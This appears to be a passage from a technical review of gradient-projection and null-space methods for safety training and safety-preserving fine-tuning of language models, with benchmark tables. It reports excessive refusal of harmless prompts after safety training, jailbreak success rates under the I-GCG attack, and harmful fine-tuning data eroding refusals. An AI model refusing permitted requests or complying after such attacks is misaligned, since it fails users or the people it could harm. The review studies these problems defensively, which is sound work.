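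The scores may also fail to show whether safety training made the models refuse reasonable requests more often, because none of the ten benchmarks directly measures this. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only its harmful prompts.

The one automated attack tested, I-GCG, searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It succeeded against 82% of requests on the original Qwen model. After SFT, it succeeded against 32% without projection and 26% with it. After DPO, the rates were 54% without projection and 24% with it. Projection didn't make the model more vulnerable, at least to this attack.

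### What drives the average gain

Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise each run by its "Avg. Gain", the mean of the ten percentage changes from the original model's scores. When they trained Qwen with SFT and then DPO, projection raised this figure from 33.98% to 42.74%, or 8.76 points. To find how much each benchmark contributed, subtract the unprojected score from the projected one, divide by the original score, and divide by ten because there are ten benchmarks. For SimpleQA this gives

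(3.03 − 0.53) / 3.33 / 10 = 0.075, or 7.5 points.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT, then DPO | With OGPSA | Contribution to the rise in Avg. Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | −0.31 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | −1.38 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | +0.04 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | +0.36 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | +7.51 |
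| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | +0.10 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | −0.20 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | +1.87 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | +0.07 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | +0.70 |
| Total | | | | +8.76 |

About 86% of the rise therefore comes from SimpleQA, on which the original model got one question in thirty right. Because the formula divides by the original score, one point on SimpleQA counts as much as 22 points on MMLU. The average gain over the other nine benchmarks is 47.1% without projection and 48.5% with it. The 12-point difference on IFEval is much better evidence that projection preserves a useful skill, but it adds less than two points to the headline figure.

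SimpleQA also dominates the average in other settings. For Qwen after SFT alone, projection raised the average gain by 5.2 points. SimpleQA contributed 8.5 points, and the other nine benchmarks together pulled the figure down. For Llama after SFT and DPO, projection raised the average gain by 13.2 points, with SimpleQA contributing 15.8. The formula also makes OGPSA look worse by exaggerating changes on WildChat. The original models refused only about 16% of prompts there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

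The cause of the collapse on SimpleQA is unclear. Qwen's MMLU score fell by little more than a point in the same run, so the model probably didn't forget most of its facts. It may have learned to decline questions it would previously have attempted. In that case, projection mainly preserved the model's willingness to answer, rather than its knowledge.

### Comparison with other remedies

If OGPSA only weakened safety training, a developer could get the same result with less computation by averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared OGPSA with this averaging, LoRA, replay on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, and GPM, which protects directions in each layer's inputs. The main differences for Qwen after SFT were as follows.

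| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 90.48 | 64.20 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| Weight averaging | 66.65 | 45.60 | 2.24 | 61.74 |
| LoRA | 95.54 | 68.80 | 0.67 | 51.39 |
| Replay | 70.38 | 26.60 | 3.47 | 53.42 |
| GPM | 86.66 | 61.60 | 1.06 | 61.92 |
| OGPSA | 87.37 | 57.60 | 3.61 | 63.03 |

Weight averaging preserved nearly as much instruction following as OGPSA but lost 24 points on StrongReject, while OGPSA lost 3. The pattern was the same for Llama after DPO, where the two methods had almost equal IFEval scores but StrongReject was 73.22 with averaging and 85.89 with OGPSA. This is good evidence that the direction of the weight change matters, not only its size.

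Replay did badly in this comparison, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues included only one mixture, with equal numbers of general and safety examples. With that mixture, Llama's StrongReject score after DPO was 57.28, barely above the original 56.59, so the general data had almost cancelled the safety training. A smaller share of general data might have worked better. The UltraFeedback answers also seem a poor choice for preserving instruction following, because Qwen's IFEval score after SFT was lower with replay than without it.

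GPM came much closer to OGPSA, with an average gain of 32.64% against 39.06%, and SimpleQA again accounts for more than the whole difference. The two methods were close on the other benchmarks, with GPM ahead on WildChat and OGPSA slightly ahead on IFEval. So this comparison gives little reason to prefer loss gradients to layer inputs, unless short factual answers matter a great deal.

OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for SFT alone and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. It processed 11% more text than SFT but took 61% longer. At SFT's speed, the extra text would account for about 12 of the 67 additional minutes. The other 55 presumably went on computing and applying the projection across eight GPUs.

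### What the reference data protects

Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations on Qwen, changing one part of the method at a time. The results only partly support the idea that each reference dataset protects the skill it was chosen for. After SFT, projecting away from the helpfulness gradient alone raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, only from 57.30 to 58.04. Projecting away from the truthfulness gradient alone raised it to 62.85, almost as high as using both gradients.

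With DPO, using both directions worked better than using either one alone. The HHH score was 90.68 with both, 88.74 with only the helpfulness direction, and 87.54 with only the truthfulness direction. Averaging the two datasets into one gradient gave an IFEval score of 61.00, compared with 63.40 for separate directions. A-GEM also uses an average gradient and has the same weakness.

One ablation replaced all the reference data with 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After SFT with this reference data, Qwen scored 3.44 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.79 without projection, and 60.63 on IFEval, compared with 57.30. Its StrongReject score was 91.23, slightly higher than without projection. Mathematics problems contain almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so OGPSA may protect something broader, such as the habit of answering a question instead of refusing it.

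OGPSA needs little reference data. Varying the number of examples per skill from 50 to 200 made no clear difference to the results, but the variation between these runs gives a rough idea of the noise. In the DPO runs, IFEval scores were 61.18, 64.33, 61.92 and 63.40 with 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, so a gap of two or three points on that test may mean little. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also give two HHH scores for Qwen after SFT with OGPSA, 89.97 and 87.07. Ordinary SFT scored between the two, so it is unclear whether OGPSA helped on this test.

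Refreshing the directions mattered much more. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed them once for all of SFT, the model scored 58.04 on IFEval and 1.02 on SimpleQA, close to its scores without projection. Refreshing every 30 steps raised the scores to 63.03 and 3.61, and refreshing every 5 steps did not clearly improve on that. Loss gradients evidently change enough during a short training run to make the original directions nearly useless.

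The DPO runs were more sensitive to the refresh interval. Refreshing every 2 steps instead of every 5 raised StrongReject from 72.64 to 80.59 but lowered IFEval from 63.40 to 59.89. A developer would have to tune the interval, and the best value for safety may not be the best for skills.

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so projecting one away from the other removes almost nothing. OGPSA can therefore work as intended only if the safety and reference gradients overlap far more than they would by chance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work. But in these results, up-to-date directions helped and outdated ones didn't, which is indirect evidence that the overlap exists.

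OGPSA also helped smaller Qwen models, though unevenly. After SFT, it raised the IFEval score from 17.19 to 23.84 in a model with 0.5 billion weights and from 51.39 to 53.97 in one with 3 billion. The larger model's HHH score fell from 80.45 to 78.75.

### Correcting the safety gradient only when it conflicts

*SAVeR²*, a method from Sun, Liu and colleagues, uses a conditional rule for reasoning models. It trains them on safety prompts and reasoning problems together, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o grades the answers to harmful prompts on whether the model identifies the danger in its reasoning, avoids harmful content, reaches an answer consistent with that reasoning, and offers a useful alternative. The reasoning problems come from mathematics, coding and other fields with checkable answers.

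At each step, Sun, Liu and colleagues compute a safety gradient s and a reasoning gradient r, and correct s with the A-GEM formula if the two conflict. They then add r, multiplied by a constant β.

With s = (2, 1) and r = (−1, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (1.5, 1.5), as before. If β is 1, the final update direction is (0.5, 2.5), and a step along it lowers both losses. The correction adds 0.5r and the β term adds another r, so the total weight on reasoning is 1.5. SAVeR² is therefore ordinary mixed training that gives the reasoning data extra weight whenever the two gradients conflict.

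Sun, Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage over a whole run. They assume that the gradient of the reasoning loss changes at a rate of at most L as the weights move. One step then changes that loss by at most its first-order effect plus L/2 times the squared length of the step. The correction ensures that the first-order effect is never harmful, so only the second term can raise the loss. Adding up all the steps gives

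rise in reasoning loss ≤ (L/2) × (sum of the squared step lengths).

If a developer takes ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, the bound becomes ten times smaller. However, the proof assumes r is the exact gradient of the reasoning objective, whereas training estimates it from a small batch.

Another part of SAVeR² widens that gap. When the conflict is strong, the projection removes much of the safety gradient, so Sun, Liu and colleagues first discard the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict with it most and compute r from the rest. This retains more of the safety gradient, but the discarded problems are the ones that most need protection. In the earlier example with a mathematics gradient of (1, 0), a coding gradient of (0, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2), only mathematics conflicts with safety. If the filter keeps only the coding problem, the safety gradient passes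 through unchanged and the mathematics loss can rise.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested versions of the method on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights. BSA (Beyond Safe Answer) tests whether both the model's reasoning and its answer are safe. MATH-500 tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests coding.

| Training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
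| Before training | 50.16 | 53.20 | 31.69 | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| No reasoning data | 98.29 | 99.20 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| Reasoning data, no gradient correction | 98.93 | 97.20 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| Full SAVeR² | 99.57 | 98.40 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |

The correction added 2.5 points on MATH-500, which recovered everything the model had lost there in safety training. On LiveCodeBench, it added 1.2 points, or two of the 166 problems. Even the full method left the model ten problems below its original LiveCodeBench score, so Sun, Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that SAVeR² eliminates the safety tax. The correction was meant to protect reasoning, but its largest effect was a rise of more than nine points on BSA, a safety test.

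The full method kept the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge nearly constant at three model sizes. The average went from 45.94 to 47.39 with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.50 to 64.82 with 7 billion and from 73.35 to 73.84 with 14 billion. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. Its BSA score rose from 47.11 to 78.40 and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

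Protecting the reasoning gradient did not prevent excessive refusals, because a model can solve mathematics problems well and still refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests. After safety training with SAVeR², it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data, with rewards for answering them, reduced the rate to 22.3%.

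### Training on conflicting preferences together

OGPSA and SAVeR² change the safety gradient to protect other skills. Developers may instead want to improve two conflicting qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rescales the gradients of different objectives before combining them. The method, GAPO, builds on MGDA, which finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. To first order, a step along that average improves every objective with a nonzero weight by the same amount. But the average leans towards the smallest gradient, which often belongs to an objective with little left to gain. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, so that objectives with more room to improve make more progress. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the weights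 from the gradients of the model's last layer only.

On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO raised Mistral-7B's harmlessness score to 7.92, compared with 5.94 for MGDA. Helpfulness was about the same, at 7.48 with GAPO and 7.34 with MGDA. The reward models that produced these scores were also used in training, so the comparison partly measures how well each method optimised them.

CAGrad's correction can work against the weights a user has chosen for the objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the correction with a rule called CAGrad-Clip, which prevents any objective from having a larger weight in the correction than the user gave it. For example, if a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and CAGrad calculates correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7, CAGrad-Clip reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that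 any point where training settles is a stationary point of the user's weighted loss.

The researchers compared their method with two others on four models with 4 billion parameters each, and asked GPT-5.1 to choose the better answer, prioritizing harmlessness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, their method won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. At lower helpfulness weights, it lost some of the match-ups.

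MMPO (Multi-Marginal Preference Optimization) also uses projection and ranks the objectives by priority. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* for a shopping site, where a model picks out technical terms from product pages and explains them. They take the gradient of the most important objective as the first direction and apply Gram–Schmidt to the rest in order of priority. They then use gradients from prompts that explicitly ask for complete, accurate or broad answers to limit how far the update can go along each direction.

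In Mao and colleagues' ablation, the projection alone raised completeness from 59.63% to 63.62% and lowered accuracy from 62.48% to 61.22%. The limits alone raised completeness to 90.16% and accuracy to 72.81%. Their equations suggest why projection did so little. The method adds up all the gradients, expresses the sum in the new perpendicular directions, and rebuilds the update from those components. Since the sum lies in the span of the gradients, the rebuilt update equals the original sum unless the limits change it.

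## Can training be confined to changes that leave chosen activations untouched?

OGPSA must keep recomputing its protected directions because loss gradients change as the model trains. Like GPM, null-space methods protect the inputs each layer receives on the reference data. When the protection is exact, training never changes those inputs, so the protected directions stay valid.

### The null space of one layer

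If a layer with weight matrix W receives inputs K on the reference data, any weight change Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves its outputs on that data unchanged, because (W + Δ)K = WK. This holds for Δ of any size, whereas keeping updates orthogonal to a loss gradient protects that loss only for small steps.

K has one column per token of reference text, so it quickly becomes too large to handle. KKᵀ has the same left null space but is only d × d for a layer with d inputs. If ΔKKᵀ = 0, then ΔKKᵀΔᵀ = 0. The diagonal entries of ΔKKᵀΔᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of ΔK, so ΔK must be zero.

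To find the null space, a developer computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are mutually perpendicular directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Each direction's stretching factor, called its eigenvalue, equals the sum of the squares of the reference inputs' components along that direction. If the eigenvalue is zero, no reference input has a component along that direction. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, scaled to length one. Multiplying a gradient G by P keeps only the part of G that lies along these directions, so GPK = 0.

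For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the reference inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both rows of KKᵀ are (5, 5), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 10, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0. The projector has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and it turns a gradient of (0.6, 0) into (0.3, −0.3). GPM's formula gives the same answer, because removing the gradient's component in the span of the inputs leaves only the component orthogonal to them.

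### Why the protection depends on a threshold

Suppose we add two more reference inputs, (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The rows of KKᵀ become (7.02, 6.98) and (6.98, 7.02). The eigenvectors are the same, but the eigenvalues are now 14 and 0.04. Neither is zero, so any nonzero change alters at least one of the four outputs.

In a language model, a thousand texts of 100 tokens each supply 100,000 input vectors to every layer. A layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs has no exact null space once 4,096 of those vectors are linearly independent, so developers choose a threshold and treat eigenvalues below it as zero.

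With a threshold of 0.05, the change (0.3, −0.3) is allowed, although it alters the outputs on the two new inputs by 0.06 and −0.06. In general, if τ is the threshold, then

sum of the squared output changes on the reference data ≤ τ × (sum of the squared entries of Δ).

The guarantee is now approximate and gets weaker as the weights move further. A higher threshold gives training more freedom but allows larger changes to the outputs. The threshold is also hard to interpret on its own, because eigenvalues depend on the scale of the activations and the amount of data. Duplicating every reference text would double all the eigenvalues, so the same threshold would protect more directions even though the data contained nothing new.

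### From editing facts to training for safety

Adam-NSCL, a continual-learning method from 2021, used this kind of projection to train networks on a sequence of tasks. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. Many editing methods treat a weight matrix in a layer as a lookup table. The input, or key, represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output, or value, represents the answer, "Paris".

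To change a set of facts with keys K₁ to new values V₁, an editor looks for a Δ that brings (W + Δ)K₁ close to V₁. An earlier method, MEMIT, adds a penalty for changing the outputs on a sample of other keys. AlphaEdit replaces that penalty with the projector and solves

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Here Kₚ contains the keys of previously edited facts, which AlphaEdit protects only with a penalty. The problem has an exact solution, so AlphaEdit can compute the weight change directly instead of training. Fang and colleagues built P from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and used an eigenvalue threshold of 0.01.

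In one test, Llama 3 8B received 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% when edited with MEMIT. Its score on questions about closely related subjects, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% under MEMIT. The drop shows that protecting a large sample of facts does not protect every fact near an edit.

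*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits, then tested larger numbers of edits. After 5,000, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in only 49% of cases, which is about chance level. After 10,000, its MMLU score had dropped from roughly 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, used to check that the model refused unsafe prompts and answered harmless ones, also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 even with 2,000 edits, possibly because it assumes a layer structure that those models don't have.

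Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits eventually use up the null space. Another possible explanation is that the threshold allows each edit to change the protected outputs slightly, and these changes add up.

Fang and colleagues suggested that null-space projection could improve a model's safety or mathematics without harming its other abilities. Niu and colleagues applied the idea to safety training in NSPO (Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization), presented at ICLR in 2026. *DNAlign* (2026) applies a similar projector to control signals added to the model's internal state, rather than to weight updates.

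### How NSPO trains a model to be safe

NSPO first runs 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and coding through the original model. It then computes one projector per layer from that layer's inputs, with an eigenvalue threshold of 0.0005. It uses the same projectors throughout training.

NSPO trains the model with a form of GRPO. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects unsafe content, scores them. GRPO compares each score with the average for that prompt. If three of four answers are safe, each safe answer gets a small positive value and the unsafe one gets a large negative value. The gradient makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. NSPO multiplies this gradient by the layer's projector before updating the weights.

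NSPO relies on the projector to preserve the model's skills and drops GRPO's KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the original model's. The threshold makes the projector's protection approximate, so small changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next, and the projectors gradually become less accurate.

Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step cannot raise the safety loss. As with OGD, this holds because the dot product of a gradient and its projection is never negative. In the two-input example, a safety gradient of (0.6, 0) becomes (0.3, −0.3), and the dot product is 0.18. But a safety gradient of (0.4, 0.4) lies entirely in the protected direction, so its projection is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

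The theorem doesn't show that enough of the gradient remains after projection to make the model safe. That depends on whether refusing harmful requests requires changes along directions that general tasks use, which we can only find out by experiment.

### What NSPO achieved

Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct on about 11,000 examples, 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Using the whole dataset made almost no difference. They tested each model on seven safety benchmarks and seven skill benchmarks. The table shows MMLU and four of the most informative skill results for each model. The first three rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of Alpaca-7B, an older and much weaker model.

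| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after NSPO | Llama before | Llama after NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 13.83 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.18 |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.88 | 19.54 | 34.15 | 16.81 |
| ALERT | 8.62 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 71.71 | 71.74 | 63.79 | 63.64 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.35 | 94.33 | 96.15 | 93.23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.65 | 81.96 | 75.44 | 76.42 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.80 | 75.05 | 27.55 | 27.10 |
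| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 24.07 | 24.05 | 13.37 | 13.43 |

Qwen became much safer with no clear loss of skill. Llama also kept its mathematics and coding scores but did worse on AlpacaEval. Its win rate fell from 96.1% to 93.2%, which means the share of comparisons it failed to win rose by about three quarters, from 3.9% to 6.8%. Either model might have shown a larger decline against a stronger opponent.

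The safety gains probably reflect more than learning to score well on the classifier used in training, because other models graded the safety benchmarks. GPT-4 graded all of them except SORRY-Bench, which has its own judge. But none of the 14 benchmarks directly measures whether the trained models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Other methods did better on some measures but had larger weaknesses on others. W-DOOR, which combines training on refusals with unlearning harmful answers, made Qwen about as safe as NSPO did. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.51% on HarmBench and 15.00% on SORRY-Bench, but accuracy on MATH fell by half, to 37.15%. BFPO, which trains on preferences for both safety and helpfulness, raised Llama's AlpacaEval score to 97.20 and its GSM8K score to 78.32, but the attack success rate on HarmBench was 4.16%, compared with 0.18% for NSPO.

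### Does the projector preserve the skills?

To separate the effect of the projector from that of reinforcement learning, Niu and colleagues also trained the models with ordinary GRPO, with and without the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but substantially reduced their general skills. Adding the penalty preserved the skills but made the models much less safe. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projector, did well on both safety and general skills.

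This is good evidence that the projector helps, because it is the only difference between NSPO and GRPO without the penalty. The comparison with the KL penalty is less conclusive. Increasing the penalty's weight would preserve more skill but allow less safety learning, so a fair comparison needs several weights. Niu and colleagues also give conflicting values for the weight they used, 0.1 in their main description and 0.001 in their table of settings.

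They then plotted how far the models' weights and activations moved. With NSPO, Qwen's weights and its activations on safety prompts moved further than with either form of GRPO. On general prompts, its activations moved less than with GRPO without the penalty and about as far as with it. This fits the idea that NSPO allows large changes in directions that general tasks rarely use. But the plots used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and doesn't reliably preserve distances.

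Changing the projector's settings had surprisingly little effect. The averages below come from Qwen's results on six safety benchmarks and seven skill benchmarks.

| Setting | Average attack success rate | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 reference examples | 4.1% | 58.8 |
| 1,024 examples | 4.9% | 59.3 |
| 1,536 examples | 4.8% | 59.4 |
| 2,048 examples | 4.5% | 59.2 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4.2% | 59.1 |
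| Threshold 0.005 | 4.4% | 59.1 |
| Threshold 0.0005 | 4.7% | 59.3 |

More examples and lower thresholds should both protect more directions, which should preserve skills but reduce safety. Niu and colleagues conclude that this happened. The threshold results follow that pattern, but lowering the threshold a hundredfold changed the average attack success rate by only half a percentage point and the average skill score by only 0.2 points. Adding examples beyond 1,024 barely changed the skill score, and the average attack success rate fell slightly instead of rising.

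The type of reference data also mattered less than one might expect. Qwen scored 24.45 on LiveCodeBench with only mathematics in the reference data and 24.37 with only code. The clearest difference was on AlpacaEval, where it scored 92.36 with only code and 94.41 with a mixture of all three types. With OGPSA, too, mathematics problems alone helped preserve instruction following. A layer's inputs on different kinds of text may have much in common, in which case protecting one skill would partly protect others.

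NSPO's training steps are also faster than ordinary GRPO's. On Llama, a step took 81 seconds with GRPO without the KL penalty, 85 with NSPO and 108 with ordinary GRPO. On Qwen, the times were 94, 102 and 129 seconds. Projection therefore adds 5–8% to the step time, but dropping the penalty saves more. The projectors together take a lot of memory, so NSPO keeps only one layer's projector on the GPU at a time.

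### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The same projection can also preserve a model's safety while it learns a new task. A developer fine-tuning a safe model can use harmful prompts as the reference data, so that the model keeps responding to them as it did before. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, also presented at ICLR 2026, describes a method called GuardSpace that does this.

GuardSpace computes its projector P from the inputs that each layer receives on 520 harmful prompts. It then places P inside the LoRA adapter, so the adapter adds BAPx to the layer's output instead of BAx. If x is one of the protected inputs, Px = 0 and the adapter has no effect, whatever the values of B and A. NSPO projects the gradient instead, and an optimizer such as Adam can turn the projected gradient into a step that leaves the null space. GuardSpace avoids this because its projector is part of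 the layer.

If the projection were exact, the fine-tuned model would process a protected prompt just as the original did and give the same probabilities for the first token of its answer. Each answer token then becomes a new input, which the projector covers only if it resembles the inputs from the harmful prompts. The method also relies on harmful prompts and ordinary tasks using different directions. Harmful prompts share much of their vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones, so the projector could stop the adapter from learning parts of the new task.

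GuardSpace's second component sets the adapter's starting values. An ordinary LoRA adapter starts at zero. GuardSpace instead splits each weight matrix into parts and ranks them by how much they contribute to the layer's outputs on harmful prompts. It freezes the parts that contribute most and starts the adapter from the 128 that contribute least.

In its main experiments, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. A classifier then measured the share of unsafe responses to unseen malicious prompts. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K mathematics problems, with and without each component.

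| Adapter | Unsafe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting values only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector accounts for nearly all the safety benefit. Adding it to an adapter with the special starting values reduced unsafe responses from 52.0% to 3.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with ordinary LoRA, which used rank 8 while GuardSpace's adapter used rank 128. In longer training, the attack success rate on another safety test stayed close to zero for all eight passes through the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it.

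GuardSpace kept the share of unsafe responses between 1.2% and 3.6% as the proportion of harmful training examples rose from 0% to 20%. With ordinary LoRA, the share of unsafe responses rose from 8.8% to 60.0%. AsFT, the best of the other methods in the comparison, was slightly safer than GuardSpace on clean data, at 2.4% against 2.8%, but reached 20.8% with 20% harmful examples.

When the projector was built from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of responses were unsafe. The share fell to 4–6% with about 220 or more prompts. Using prompts from other harmful datasets changed the results only slightly. In these tests, a few hundred prompts were therefore enough to protect against other prompts as well, though the guarantee covers only the prompts used to build the projector.

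GuardSpace had a weaker advantage on other models. After training on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 3.2% of prompts with GuardSpace and 30.0% with LoRA, though its accuracy was one point lower with GuardSpace. On Gemma-2-9B, the unsafe response rate was 50.0% with LoRA and 2.8% with both GuardSpace and SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data. Accuracy was 76.2% with SafeInstr and 70.2% with GuardSpace, both below the original Gemma's 77.2%.

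### Protecting a layer's outputs

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, put the projector on the other side of the adapter. They run harmful prompts and safe answers through the original model and find the 32 directions that account for most of each layer's output. If the columns of U are those directions, the projector is

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. SaLoRA's adapter contributes CBAx to the output, so it can't change the output along any of the 32 directions. SaLoRA adjusts the frozen weights to cancel the adapter's contribution at the start of training.

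SaLoRA prevents an adapter from changing a layer's output along protected directions, but the output can still change in other directions. Suppose the output on a harmful prompt is (1, 0), and the only protected output direction is (1, 0). If an unconstrained adapter would add (0.3, 0.2), SaLoRA removes the first component and the output becomes (1, 0.2). GuardSpace, by contrast, would leave the output at (1, 0), provided the prompt's input to the layer lay within its protected input directions.

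SaLoRA also restricts the adapter on every input, whereas GuardSpace restricts it only along the input directions that harmful prompts use. However, SaLoRA blocks fewer than 1% of the output directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs.

Li, Si and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They built the projector from 70% of AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, and tested the models on the rest, so the test prompts closely resembled the reference data. The figures below are the shares of unsafe responses with rank-16 adapters.

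| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA kept the Llama models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning. Mistral became safer than before, and preserving its original behaviour can't explain this improvement. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened other features, making the safety features relatively stronger.

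They also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the original model's activations to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from benign ones. The probe's accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer of the LoRA-tuned model but stayed close to the original with SaLoRA. This supports their explanation that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the activations behind refusals and that the projector preserves them.

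After training on commonsense questions with rank-16 adapters, Llama-2-chat-7B averaged 62.9% accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. The share of unsafe responses was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. But SaLoRA, like GuardSpace, also changes the adapter's starting values, choosing them to suit the new task. With ordinary starting values, SaLoRA was less accurate than LoRA, probably because the projector made training harder.

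Li, Si and colleagues did not test the new starting values without the projector, so their results don't show how much of the safety benefit comes from the projector. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports an attempt to reproduce SaLoRA in its own setting, where SaLoRA did worse than all the other methods reported, and leaves it out of the comparison. That paper's training data included harmful examples, while Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, so SaLoRA may not withstand data that directly trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

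## Can gradient surgery keep fine-tuning on user data from undoing safety?

GuardSpace and SaLoRA fix their protected directions before training begins. Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad checks for a conflict at every training step and corrects the task gradient only when it finds one.

The method is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Some of a customer's examples may pair harmful requests with compliant answers, and the provider doesn't know which ones do. But the provider has a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. In most of the experiments, the trusted set had 100 examples and the customer's dataset had 1,000.

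The provider could mix the trusted examples into the customer's data, which is a form of replay called SafeInstr. With Gemma-3-4B, this worked when harmful examples were rare. The model responded unsafely to 3.1% of harmful test prompts when 5% of the customer's data was harmful. That rose to 37.5% when 25% was harmful, at which point the 250 harmful examples outnumbered the 100 safe ones. With Lisa, which alternates between the two datasets and penalises drift, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 13.1% to 44.5%.

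### How SafeGrad changes a step

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient u of the task loss on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the gradient a of the safety loss on a batch of trusted examples.
3. If u · a is negative, use the A-GEM formula to remove u's component along a, and call the result u′. Otherwise, u′ = u.
4. Move the weights a short distance along −(u′ + ρa), where ρ is a constant, normally 1.

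This is the SAVeR² rule with the roles reversed, so safety is the protected objective. As before, a correction has the same effect as giving the protected loss extra weight for that step.

In SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues also change the safety loss to the KL divergence, which compares the original model's next-token probabilities with those of the model in training. If the original model gives a token probability p and the current model gives it q, the KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. A supervised loss would instead reward the model for producing the trusted answers word for word.

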